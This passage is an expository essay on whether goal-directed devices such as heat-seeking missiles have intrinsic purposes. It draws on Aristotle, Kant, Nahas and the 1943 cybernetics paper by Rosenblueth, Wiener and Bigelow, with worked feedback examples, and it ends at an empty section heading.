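# Whether goal-directed devices such as heat-seeking missiles have purposes of their own

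## What does it mean to say that a missile has a purpose of its own?

A heat-seeking missile senses the infrared radiation coming from an aircraft, chiefly from its engines, and steers towards the source. When the aircraft turns, the missile turns too, correcting its course until it reaches the aircraft, loses track of it or runs out of speed. People naturally say that such a missile is trying to reach the plane. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed since the early twentieth century over whether statements like this are literally true of machines. Some hold that the missile's own mechanism makes it goal-directed. Others hold that the missile, like a hammer, has a purpose only because people made it or use it for one, and that only those people are trying to hit anything.

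The same words come just as easily for a falcon chasing a pigeon, and the two pursuits are more alike than one might guess. Researchers at Oxford used miniature GPS receivers to track peregrines attacking dummy targets, which a falconer threw or a drone towed. As the University of Oxford's *Peregrine falcon* explains for general readers, the last stage of the attacks followed proportional navigation, a steering law familiar from guided missiles. The law concerns the line of sight, the imaginary straight line from pursuer to target:

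turn rate of the pursuer = N × rate at which the line of sight rotates

Here N is a constant called the gain. If the line of sight rotates at 2 degrees per second and N is 3, the pursuer turns at 6 degrees per second. The law works because two bodies are on course to collide when the line between them keeps its direction while the distance shrinks, and turning this way tends to stop the line from rotating. Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*, tested captive-bred gyrfalcons on their first flights against robotic targets. The law modelled their paths well too, but with a lower N than for peregrines, which meant slower turns and a longer path to the target.

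A good fit of this kind describes a path, but it doesn't show what inside the bird produces that path, let alone whether bird and missile are trying to reach their targets in the same sense. One person may say they are, because they do the same thing. Another may say they aren't, because engineers gave the missile its task, while nobody gave the falcon its own. A third may agree that they aren't, but because a falcon that keeps missing goes hungry and nothing comparable happens to a missile. These people have different ideas of what makes a purpose a thing's own.

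### Purpose, goal, function and use

In the broad sense, a purpose is any end for the sake of which something exists, happens or acts, so a coat peg has a purpose and so does a person walking to the station. "Goal", "function" and "use" are narrower terms. A goal is an end state that a system pursues, which means the system is organised so that its behaviour tends towards that state and adjusts when something disturbs it. Philosophers call such a system goal-directed, and the term does not imply that the system is aware or deliberates. A function is what a thing, or a part of a thing, is for. A use is what somebody does with a thing in carrying out a plan. In *Produced to Use*, Vermaas argues that such plans characterise artefacts better than functions do.

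A coat peg has a function but no goal. Its function is to hold coats, even when none are hanging on it, but if a coat slips off, the peg does nothing about it. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that a knife can likewise have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

A gun serves a goal only when someone uses it for one. The marksman wants to hit the target and makes all the corrections, and nothing corrects the bullet once it has left the barrel. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) remarked in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that reaching a goal is not intrinsic to a gun's performance, since a person can also fire one at random.

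A homing missile differs from both because it corrects its own course after launch, and its behaviour tends towards the aircraft whatever the pilot who fired it does next. The missile also has a function, which is to bring aircraft down, and people put it to various uses, such as defending a convoy or being displayed in a museum. Something can have a function without pursuing a goal. A missile in its crate keeps its function, but it is not pursuing a goal because it is not behaving in any way. Its fins have a function in flight, but no one would say that a fin has a goal.

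Tugby defends the view that a thing performs a function when it contributes to the goal of some system. The coat peg has no goals of its own, so that system must be the household. The missile's fins could contribute to the goal of the missile, if it has one, or to the goal of the people who field it. Tugby also warns against treating "goal", "function" and "purpose" as interchangeable. A thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system, but scientists who speak of goals and functions do not imply that every such system is a purposeful agent. So "the missile is goal-directed" is a weaker claim than "the missile has a purpose of its own", and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

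### The older contrast between made things and living things

Philosophers distinguished an artefact's purposes from an organism's long before anyone built a guided weapon. In the *Physics*, Aristotle held that animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire each have an internal source of motion and rest, where motion includes growth and alteration. A bed, considered as a bed, has no such impulse to change, although its wood does. Aristotle cited Antiphon's point that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. The source of an artefact's production is also outside the artefact, as a builder is outside the house.

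Aristotle thought that there can be purposes in nature without a planning mind. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He wrote that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature.

Missiles fit this scheme awkwardly. Beds and coats have neither an inner source of motion nor an inner source of production, so they don't show which of the two matters. A missile has something like an inner source of motion, since it carries its own motor and steering, but it no more contains the source of its own production than a bed does. In terms of Aristotle's image, engineers have put the art of steering into the metal, but not the art of building missiles. An Aristotelian could reply that the motion belongs to the burning propellant and the current in the circuits rather than to the missile,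 just as the shoot belongs to the wood rather than to the bed. Whether that reply works depends on how much the arrangement of the parts matters, and in a missile it matters more than almost anything else.

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) ties a thing's inner purposiveness to how it is produced. Kant distinguished this from usefulness to something else. Sandy soil left by a retreating sea suits pine trees, for example, but this makes the sand purposive only relative to the pines. His provisional formula for inner purposiveness is that a thing is "both cause and effect of itself", which he explained using a tree. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself as an individual, because it grows by turning outside matter into its own material. Its parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but they also sustain it, and repeatedly stripping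 them kills it.

Kant drew two requirements from the tree. The parts of the thing must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets only the first requirement. Each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel makes another, and a watch does not replace a lost part or repair itself. Kant concluded that only an organised being has parts that are each both an end and a means in relation to the others.

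By Kant's standard, a missile is like a watch. Its infrared sensor serves its steering, the steering serves the approach to the target, and the fins would be useless without the sensor. But the sensor did not grow the fins, and if a fin snaps off, the missile will not grow it back. The missile steers much as a falcon does, but this similarity is irrelevant to Kant's standard, which sets the falcon apart because its wings, eyes and gut build and maintain each other.

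Kant treated the idea of a natural purpose as regulative, meaning that it guides how human beings must judge and investigate organisms, and he did not offer it as knowledge of how organisms come about. He allowed that an understanding higher than the human might explain them by mechanism alone. Citing his contrast as a plain fact about birds and missiles therefore goes further than he did. Kant's "relative" purposiveness is also not quite what later writers usually mean by extrinsic purpose. His term refers to the usefulness of one thing for another, as with the sand and the pines, while theirs refers to a purpose that a thing has only because a maker or user gives it one. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) uses the later form of the contrast, in which a knife gets its purpose from its creator or user, while an organism's own activity directs it towards growth, survival and reproduction.

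### Three senses of "intrinsic"

The later form of the contrast packs several ideas into the word "intrinsic", and they do not always go together.

In a structural sense, a purpose is intrinsic when the directedness depends on the thing's own structure and dispositions. A disposition is a way the thing would behave under given conditions, as a fragile glass would break if dropped. The heat-seeking missile has an intrinsic purpose in this sense because its sensor, circuits and fins would make it go left if the aircraft banked left. The gun does not, because nothing in it makes its shots converge on one thing rather than another. A purpose can be intrinsic in this sense even if the thing needs something from outside, as the missile needs the aircraft's heat to steer and the falcon needs to see its prey.

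A purpose can also be intrinsic in the sense of being independent, meaning that it does not derive from any other agent's purposes. The coat peg's purpose is clearly not independent. People disagree about the missile, because its own mechanism steers it but engineers chose that mechanism to bring down aircraft.

Finally, in what could be called the beneficiary sense, a purpose belongs to a thing when the thing itself can gain or lose by the outcome. Nahas includes this sense and adds to it when he describes the individual organism as both the place where purposiveness originates and the beneficiary when its goals are achieved.

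The missile's pursuit of the aircraft is intrinsic in the structural sense, judging by how it would respond to every turn the aircraft might make, but it does not seem to be intrinsic in the beneficiary sense. A missile that hits its target blows up, and one that misses falls into the sea, and it is hard to say what would make either outcome better for the missile. No condition of the missile seems to count as good or bad for the missile itself. Damage to its sensor, for example, is bad for the air force that bought it. The fact that the missile is destroyed when it succeeds does not settle the matter, since salmon commonly die after spawning, and a thermostat survives every success without being any better off.

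Falcons provide another case where the senses differ. When the Oxford peregrines dived at a dummy on a string, they chased that particular object because people had arranged for them to do so. To that extent, their pursuit depended on human purposes. Yet the birds could still gain or lose by what they did, for instance by being fed or breaking a wing. An argument that something has a stake in what it does therefore doesn't establish that its task is independent of human purposes, or the reverse.

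### Two ways of depending on a designer

Everyone agrees that missiles depend on people, but there is dispute over the kind of dependence. A garden wall shows the difference. A builder made the wall two metres high, so its height depends causally on the builder's work. But the stack of bricks is what makes it two metres high today, and it would stay that height if everyone forgot why it was there. The wall also marks the boundary between two properties, which is a different sort of fact. It consists partly in what the neighbours, or the law, take the wall to mark, and the same bricks would mark nothing if nobody had ever treated them as a boundary.

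A device is causally dependent on its designers if, without them, it would not exist or would not work as it does. It is constitutively dependent on them if the intentions of its designers or users are part of what makes it true that the device has a goal. All parties agree that missiles are causally dependent on their designers. They disagree about whether a missile's having the aircraft as its goal is also constitutively dependent on them.

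A missile exists because somebody planned it, but that alone does not settle whether its purpose is its own. The gyrfalcons that Brighton and colleagues flew would not have existed without a breeder's plans, yet it would be odd to infer that a gyrfalcon pursues its prey only because the breeder means it to. The comparison is imperfect, since an engineer designs a missile's guidance circuit but a breeder does not design a bird's nervous system. Still, it shows that a thing can have a purpose of its own even if it would not exist without somebody's plans.

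A designer's purpose does not automatically give the product a goal. People design clocks for a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a clock's movement is not directed toward any particular final state. A maker's intention may be enough to give a clock a function, but a device must behave in a certain way to be goal-directed.

If everyone connected with a missile forgot what it was for while it was in flight, its path would not change. On the view that its goal depends only causally on its designers, it would still be after the aircraft. But if the goal is partly constituted by people's current intentions, the missile would now be only a metal tube that keeps turning towards something hot. A defender of constitutive dependence can avoid that result by tying the goal to past intentions, such as those that guided the design, since forgetting them later doesn't undo them. The dependence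 could also be partial, with the mechanism determining that the missile has some goal and the designers' intentions determining that the goal is an aircraft and not just a source of heat.

### The main positions

Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". On their account, its purpose shows in how it uses signals from the target to correct its behaviour. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel also took goal-directed systems seriously but, as Tugby explains, held that science can in principle restate all talk of goals in purely mechanistic terms. Tugby disagrees because he thinks many cases of goal-directedness rest on real powers in things, which a mechanistic restatement does not capture.

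The opposing view, that machines get their purposes from people, is older than guided weapons. Nahas finds it in the American psychologist Howard Warren, who maintained in 1916 that a self-regulating system has a purpose only to the extent that someone gives it one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that a machine's purposes are derived from its makers and users, but thinks human purposes are derived too, from natural selection. John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold, in different ways, that minds have a directedness of their own that nobody gave them.

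On another view, only living things have purposes of their own. Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, objected that the 1943 account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) raise a related objection to evolutionary biology. They argue that natural selection gives a natural explanation of extrinsic purposiveness, the kind that once seemed to require an intelligent designer. But they think it overlooks the intrinsic purposiveness of organisms, which must already be struggling to exist before selection can act on them. Nahas adds that artefacts have purposes only because agents make and use them, so an account of the missile has to start from an account of creatures like the falcon.

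## Why did the 1943 paper call a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful?

The argument about the torpedo grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services, as Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. Over the next two years he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to calculate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener (1948) explained in *Cybernetics* that aircraft had become so fast that gunners had to aim ahead of the plane, at a point where it and the shell would meet some seconds later.

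A pilot can turn during those seconds, but only in limited ways. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot out or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a pilot under fire tends to fall back on training. Wiener therefore hoped to forecast the plane's path statistically from its recent movements. Galison (1994), in an earlier article also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, described the hardware as vacuum tubes, resistors and condensers designed to replicate the intentions of a hidden enemy pilot.

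Bigelow also built a test on the ground, which Wiener (1942) described in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. The control felt misleading and set the second spot's speed rather than its position, so nobody could follow the first spot accurately. A circuit used statistics from earlier runs to predict the gap between the two spots, with considerable success.

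Real aircraft were harder to predict. Wiener tested his method on two recorded flights, predicting 20 seconds ahead and counting any burst within 40 yards as a hit. He compared it with a simple rule that extended a straight line from a point in the plane's recent past. On the flight he had used to design his method, it scored 43 hits and the simple rule scored 41. On the other flight, his method scored 48 and the rule scored 53. He told his sponsors that his method brought no practical improvement.

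A gun with the predictor was still very different from a homing torpedo, because its shell received no signals from the plane after leaving the barrel. But the project had pushed Wiener and Bigelow to describe people and circuits in the same terms, because a human gun-pointer was usually a working part of the fire-control system and another human was flying the target. They also came to believe that feedback, the use of a remaining error to guide the next movement, was extremely important in voluntary human action. As Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, engineers had long used feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats. The new step was to generalise the idea as widely as possible.

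Arturo Rosenblueth, who co-wrote the paper, was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School. He had worked there with Walter Cannon, known for his research on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal conditions. Nahas thinks Cannon's influence on the paper's view of purpose is much less clear than his general influence on the field. Homeostasis keeps an organism alive, whereas a torpedo's steering does nothing to preserve the torpedo. Rosenblueth later wrote a book chapter on homeostasis that doesn't mention purpose.

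### Thermostats and governors before 1943

Some American philosophers and psychologists in the behaviourist movement had already tried to define purpose by what an organism does. Behaviourists studied minds through behaviour and distrusted introspection, but this group wanted to keep the concept of purpose. Two of them, Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, taught Wiener when he was a graduate student at Harvard, though Nahas calls the evidence that they influenced the 1943 paper limited and circumstantial. Wiener evidently thought he was going beyond the behaviourists, since he complained in a 1942 letter that none of them had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour.

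In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), Holt imagined a small water-animal with an eye-spot on each side of its front end. A nerve connects each eye-spot to a fin on the opposite side at the back. If light strikes the right eye-spot, the left fin beats and the body swings to the right. With only that connection the animal could only turn, but because it has both, it turns until the light reaches both eye-spots and then swims towards the light. Holt compared a single reflex to a lit rocket, which flies wherever it is pointing. He thought that behaviour proper begins when several reflexes together relate the animal to something outside it.

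A heat-seeking missile is, in effect, Holt's rocket with the second eye added. Yet Holt did not think of purpose as the pursuit of an end. He described it as a course of action with regard to the environment, and denied that it involves contemplating any end. In his view, an observer who has described how the animal's movements depend on the light has described its purpose.

Howard Warren, a psychologist at Princeton, began *A study of purpose* (1916) hoping to find common ground between mechanists and vitalists. Vitalists believed that living things contain a special non-physical force. Warren compared purposive behaviour to a governor, the device that regulates a wheel's speed, and saw no need to credit the governor with such a force. According to Nahas, *A study of purpose. III* (1916) contains one of the earliest suggestions that a self-regulating machine might be teleological, or directed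 towards an end. But Warren traced such a machine's purpose to whoever gave it one, and he also wanted purpose to involve anticipation.

Perry was the most careful of the three about what the machines could prove. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry began by separating purpose from mere tendency. A sliding object tends to come to rest, and cooling water tends to form ice, but nothing happens in either case for the sake of the rest or the ice. For that phrase to apply, the fact that an event leads to one outcome and not another must help to explain why the event takes place. Perry then described a more promising process, which he called compensatory adjustment:

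O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

Here O₁ is the organism's normal state, Eₐ is the change that the environment causes, and Oᵣ is the organism's response. The response cancels the change, so the organism returns to its normal state. Coughing, for instance, clears a foreign particle from the larynx. An ordinary clock runs down, but Perry wrote that a clock would resemble an organism in this respect if it rewound its own spring whenever the tension ran out. A thermostat also fits the formula. If an open window cools a room by three degrees, the heater warms it by three.

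According to Nahas, Perry accepted that people might find it useful to call such adjustment purposive, but he doubted that it was purpose in the full sense. The response makes up for the disturbance, but nothing so far shows that it occurs in order to do so. Perry thought that talk of means and ends begins to be justified with learning. An animal in a puzzle box tries one action after another, and a single persisting drive explains why it keeps trying and determines what counts as success. Its actions are means because it keeps or drops them according to whether they work.

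A missile with only one way of steering would fail Perry's stricter test, because it could not try another when that one failed. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set no such test. Their examples of purposeful machines were not entirely new, but they called such machines purposeful without Perry's hesitation and made feedback central to their account.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with two ways of studying a thing. A functional study examines its structure and internal organisation. A behaviouristic study leaves these out and examines how the thing's output depends on its input. Output is any change the thing produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the thing. Behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a falling stone's motion counts as behaviour, as a falcon's does. This definition is so broad that they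 spend most of the paper narrowing it down.

The paper first divides behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for its output, perhaps from a store that something else filled earlier, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A missile under power is active because it burns its own fuel. A stone in flight is passive because all its energy came from the throw, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that stays in the moving air. The paper subdivides only active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless, so a hawk circling on rising air in search of prey would not count as purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have noticed a problem here, since, as Nahas points out, they allowed for behaviour that is both passive and purposeful in a 1950 paper.

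The 1943 paper defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and as purposeless, or random, otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with something else. For the missile, that condition is being in the same place as the aircraft at the same moment. The definition mentions no wish, plan or idea of the target, so it can apply to a machine. It also ties every goal to something beyond the behaving object. This suits pursuit well but growth or healing less well, since a healing wound does not obviously come into correlation with anything else.

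Rosenblueth and colleagues then divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, a word they warn engineers use in two ways. In an amplifier, some of the output may return as input with the same sign and strengthen it, which is positive feedback. Negative feedback opposes the error, using signals from the goal to restrict movements that would otherwise overshoot. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

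That leaves a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, in which an action receives no signals from the goal once it has begun. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the strike. Engineers could also set a machine to hit a lamp although nothing in the machine responds to light. These examples are hard to reconcile with the remark, in the same passage, that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that a signal from the goal must start every purposeful action, while only teleological behaviour keeps adjusting to such signals. This fits the snake, which has to see the frog before it strikes, but not the machine, because the only signal from the lamp seems to reach the person who aims the machine. It is also unclear why that machine counts as purposeful if a well-aimed gun does not.

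The last distinction is between predictive and non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of predicting where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards a place the mouse has not yet reached. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to anticipate only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. A creature's senses and internal organisation limit what it can predict. For example, a bloodhound following a trail by smell gets information about distance but not enough to extrapolate a path. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can manage.

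A missile that always pointed straight at the heat would behave like the amoeba. One that uses the line-of-sight law described earlier behaves like the cat, heading for a collision point ahead of the aircraft. Judged by behaviour alone, this is prediction, even though the missile need not calculate the aircraft's future position. On this account, a heat-seeking missile shows active, purposeful, predictive behaviour under feedback control, and so does a falcon chasing a pigeon.

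"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that each of these divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder. One could equally well sort behaviour into continuous and discontinuous. The paper prefers its own scheme partly because it lets the same analysis apply to machines and organisms. A classification chosen for bringing out what the two have in common cannot serve as independent evidence that missiles and falcons are alike in having purposes.

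### The roulette wheel, the clock and the gun

Rosenblueth and colleagues introduced the torpedo while rejecting the view that all machines are purposeful. They contrasted it with three machines that each have a purpose in some sense, but for different reasons.

The roulette wheel shows that a designer's purpose is not enough to make a device intrinsically purposeful. Its manufacturer takes great trouble to ensure that the ball favours no number, so the design succeeds when the wheel's performance is directed at nothing. A clock shows that order is not enough either, even when someone designed the order for a purpose, because the hands pass through twelve as they pass through every other position and then carry on. The gun shows that being used for a purpose is not enough, since people can also fire it at random.

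People design and use torpedoes, as they do the other three machines, so design and use don't set the torpedo apart. It differs because its performance includes a final condition, contact with a ship, and it corrects its course to bring that condition about. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore concluded that attaining a goal is intrinsic to the torpedo's performance but not to the gun's. The paper added that the word "servomechanism" was coined specifically for such machines.

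This supports the earlier point that a designer's purpose does not automatically give the product a goal, but it does not prove that the designer's purpose is irrelevant to whether the torpedo has one. A banknote needs both the right printing and a bank that issued it, so the fact that a bank's decision can't turn a blank sheet into a banknote doesn't show that printing alone is enough. Similarly, the three contrasts don't rule out that the torpedo might need both its steering mechanism and somebody's intentions before it counts as having the goal of sinking ships, or even of making contact with them.

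A homing torpedo differs from a bullet in how it would respond to a target after release, not in whether people can use it aimlessly. A crew can also launch a homing torpedo at random, into what they take to be empty water. If a ship then came within range of its sensor, the torpedo would turn towards the ship, whatever the crew wanted, while a bullet would not turn towards anything.

The definition of a goal may also fail to exclude the clock. The philosopher Richard Taylor soon objected that a clock that happened to break down at midnight would meet the definition.

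### How feedback corrects an error, and how it can make one worse

Suppose that a torpedo is 100 metres to the left of the course it needs, and that it corrects itself in steps. Each correction removes a fraction k of the error, so that

next error = (1 − k) × present error

With k = 0.5, the torpedo removes half the error with each correction. With k = 2.2, it turns so hard that it ends up further out on the right than it had been on the left. In the table, a minus sign means an error on the right. In the last row, the target also moves 10 metres away between corrections.

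| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, still target | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| k = 1.5, still target | 100 | −50 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.25 |
| k = 2.2, still target | 100 | −120 | 144 | −172.8 | 207.4 |
| k = 0.5, moving target | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

If k is below 1, the torpedo approaches its course from one side. If k is between 1 and 2, it overshoots by less each time and settles. If k is above 2, every correction leaves a larger error than before. Engineers call feedback damped when something in the system makes these swings die away. Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrate undamped feedback with a machine that steers towards a moving light. It overshoots, receives a stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots further, and finally misses the light.

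A real device can get into this trouble without an extremely strong correction. Delay is one possible cause, as Wiener noted of ships' steering engines. Suppose k = 1.2. If the torpedo always acts on an up-to-date reading, its errors shrink quickly, from 100 metres to −20, 4 and −0.8. But if it has been 100 metres out for a while and each correction uses the reading from one step before, the errors become 100, −20, −140, −116, 52 and 191.2, and the swings keep growing. By the time each correction takes effect, the error it was meant for has changed or even switched sides.

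Wiener and Bigelow knew this pattern from machines and wondered whether it occurred in people. They asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot when they tried to pick up a pencil, and then oscillate uncontrollably. He answered at once that doctors knew of one, called purpose tremor, which was often associated with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient lifting a glass of water. At rest the patient shows no obvious disorder, but as the glass nears the mouth the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

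Too little feedback is just as damaging. Wiener mentions tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that destroys the sense of where one's limbs are. Patients cannot pick up the pencil at all unless they can make up for the loss, for instance by watching what they are doing. Wiener inferred that some of the nervous system's most typical activity runs in a circle, out through the muscles and back in through the senses, rather than only from the senses to the muscles.

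Wiener called the tremor a most significant confirmation of the hypothesis. It was better evidence than a comparison made up afterwards, because he and Bigelow had described the symptom from engineering principles before they learned of the disease. But a similar wobble does not prove a similar cause, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" presents its account of the cerebellum only tentatively ("venture to suggest"). Even if that account is right, the tremor is evidence that people and servomechanisms correct errors in a similar way, and it cannot settle whether the torpedo's purpose is its own.

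The moving target in the table's last row shows another limit of simple feedback. The error shrinks quickly at first but settles at 20 metres, because correcting half of that error removes 10 metres and the target's next movement adds 10 metres back. In general, the lag is 10/k. A stronger correction reduces the lag but brings the torpedo closer to oscillating.

The torpedo can reduce its error by predicting the target's movement. If each correction includes the 10 metres it expects the target to move, an error of 20 metres falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. But this works only if the target continues as before. If the target reverses when the error is zero, the torpedo moves 10 metres one way and the target moves 10 metres the other, which leaves them 20 metres apart after a single step. Wiener had met the same difficulty with his predictor. Settings that worked very well while a plane flew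 straight made the predictor overshoot enormously when the plane changed course, and he came to see the problem as a compromise between accuracy and stability.

### A matter of interpretation or a matter of fact?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. This wording might suggest that purpose depends on the interpreter, yet the paper also calls some machines intrinsically purposeful.

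Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behavior was relatively vague, and even that this made it largely meaningless for deciding cases. They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses that purpose, but doesn't choose which muscles contract, by how much or in what order. They thought this explained why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary action by stimulating the motor areas of the brain, since the stimulation triggers a movement but not a purpose. They called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

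That may well be right about people, but it does not extend to torpedoes without further argument. A torpedo has no voluntary activity to be aware of, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" did not suggest that it had. According to the paper, people and torpedoes share feedback. An engineer can test whether a torpedo uses feedback by moving the target and seeing whether the torpedo turns.

One reading of "may be interpreted" removes much of the tension. A doctor may interpret a shadow on an X-ray as a fracture, but the interpretation doesn't cause the fracture. In the same way, an observer may interpret the torpedo's path as directed at the ship because signals from the ship control the path. On this reading, interpretation would be how people recognise the purpose, not part of what makes the torpedo purposeful.

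The wording near the end of the paper makes this reading harder to sustain. After restricting "teleological" to behaviour that the error controls, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The definition was supposed to add precision, but it depends on interpretation again. Interpretation might be needed here. Experiments can establish that a missile turns when a hot object moves, but to say how large its error is, someone must also say what would count as zero error: arriving at the heat source, arriving at the aircraft, or merely keeping the source in the middle of the sensor's view. In ordinary cases these go together, so the choice hardly matters. Still, the paper shows at most that there is a fact about whether the missile is under feedback control, not that there is an equally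 plain fact about which end state is the goal.

### Intrinsic to what?

A second tension is that Rosenblueth and colleagues use a behaviouristic method to identify intrinsically purposeful machines, though they say this method omits a thing's "intrinsic organization" and call the omission fundamental. They seem to exclude the inside of the torpedo from their study and then claim to find a purpose there.

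"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" probably uses "intrinsic" in a different sense the second time. It says that attaining a goal is not intrinsic to a gun's performance, and it describes servomechanisms as machines with intrinsic purposeful behaviour. In both statements, "intrinsic" applies to what the machine does rather than what it contains. The torpedo's purpose is intrinsic because a full description of its behaviour has to mention the ship, whereas a full description of the gun's behaviour need not mention the marksman's target.

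Behaviour alone can reveal whether a missile is guided by its target, but only if one observes enough of it. Two missiles could follow the same winding path to the same aircraft, even if one has a heat sensor and the other has no sensor and follows a stored course that, by an extraordinary coincidence, matches the aircraft's turns. An observer of this one flight could not tell them apart. But if the aircraft had turned the other way, only the first missile would have followed. A behaviouristic study examines how output depends on input, so it can detect the difference by varying the input over many flights, without anyone opening the casing.

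The 1943 sense of "intrinsic" is therefore close to the structural sense set out earlier, but it includes only the missile's dispositions, not the sensor, circuits and fins that give rise to them. The 1943 paper did treat mechanism as important. It noted that a machine that tracks a moving light predictively needs a photocell or something like it, and a structure that can interpret what the cell receives. But as Rosenblueth and Wiener said in a 1945 paper quoted by Nahas, different physical structures can yield the same output for the same input.

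This is why "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" could put missiles and animals in one class while insisting on how different they are inside. The paper describes organisms as mainly proteins and other large, complex molecules, and machines as mainly metal. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones working at the same time, while a television receiver builds up its picture by scanning one point after another, like a retina with a single very fast cone. The paper jokes that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat. Nahas accordingly reads the comparison as an analogy of proportion, in which the torpedo stands to the ship as the cat stands to the mouse. This compares two relations and does not imply that the torpedo resembles a cat in any other way.

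This method leaves out the other two senses of "intrinsic". Suppose that one torpedo came from an arms factory and an exact duplicate formed by chance. They would respond to ships in the same way, so a behaviouristic study would have to classify them together, although only the first had designers with purposes. Nor would such a study show whether hitting the ship was good or bad for either of them. Nahas goes slightly too far in complaining that, once purpose is just behaviour of a certain kind, it is no longer clear what extrinsic purpose would contrast with. The paper does contrast the torpedo with things like the gun, whose goals belong only to their users. But its method cannot distinguish a goal that a machine received from its designers from one that it received from nobody, so calling the torpedo intrinsically purposeful was not a claim about where its goal came from.

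### Is purpose independent of causes?

Towards the end of the paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues say that purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They thought that scientists had rightly rejected the idea that a cause can come after its effect, but had wrongly given up the concept of purpose along with it. The two ideas can seem connected because, if a missile turns left now in order to hit an aircraft in five seconds, the future hit seems to be causing the present turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues added that teleological behaviour is not opposed to determinism, and that a feedback device can be as deterministic as any other machine.

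Even so, it is odd to say that purpose has nothing to do with causes, since infrared radiation reaching a missile's sensor causes the missile to turn. Nahas considers three ways of making sense of the remark.

On one reading, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" contrasts ordinary causation, which runs in a line, with the circular causation in feedback. The missile's turn changes what its sensor receives, which changes the next turn. Each trip round the circle takes time, so no effect comes before its cause. Nahas finds this reading plausible but notes that the remark is about purposefulness in general. The paper classifies the snake's strike as purposeful, though the strike involves no such circle.

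Alternatively, talk of purpose might only describe behaviour, or help people think about it, without explaining it. Saying that the missile is after the aircraft would then summarise where it goes under various conditions, and only the circuits would explain why it goes there. Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who admired the paper, later took a similar view of organisms. This view fits the paper's advice that a teleological study should avoid problems of causality and concern itself merely with purpose, though how well it fits depends on what "causality" meant there, which the paper never spelled out.

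Nahas himself favours an interpretation based on the two methods of study. On this reading, causes belong to the functional study of a thing's internal workings, and purposes to the behaviouristic study of its dealings with its surroundings. Asking how a future hit could cause a present turn would then confuse the two, much like asking which transistor in a computer is winning the game of chess. The paper's closing sentence supports this interpretation, because it links causality to one-way functional relationships and teleology to behaviour.

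This seems the best reading of the text, though it leaves "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" not entirely consistent. The paper says that signals from the goal modify and guide the behaving object, and "modify" and "guide" are hard to read as anything but causal words. Without them, little would distinguish a missile that follows an aircraft from one whose stored course happens to match the aircraft's turns. It would have been enough for the paper's argument to claim, more modestly, that the missile's present turn depends on present and past signals from the aircraft and not on anything that has yet to happen.

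## Does the feedback account count too many things as purposeful?

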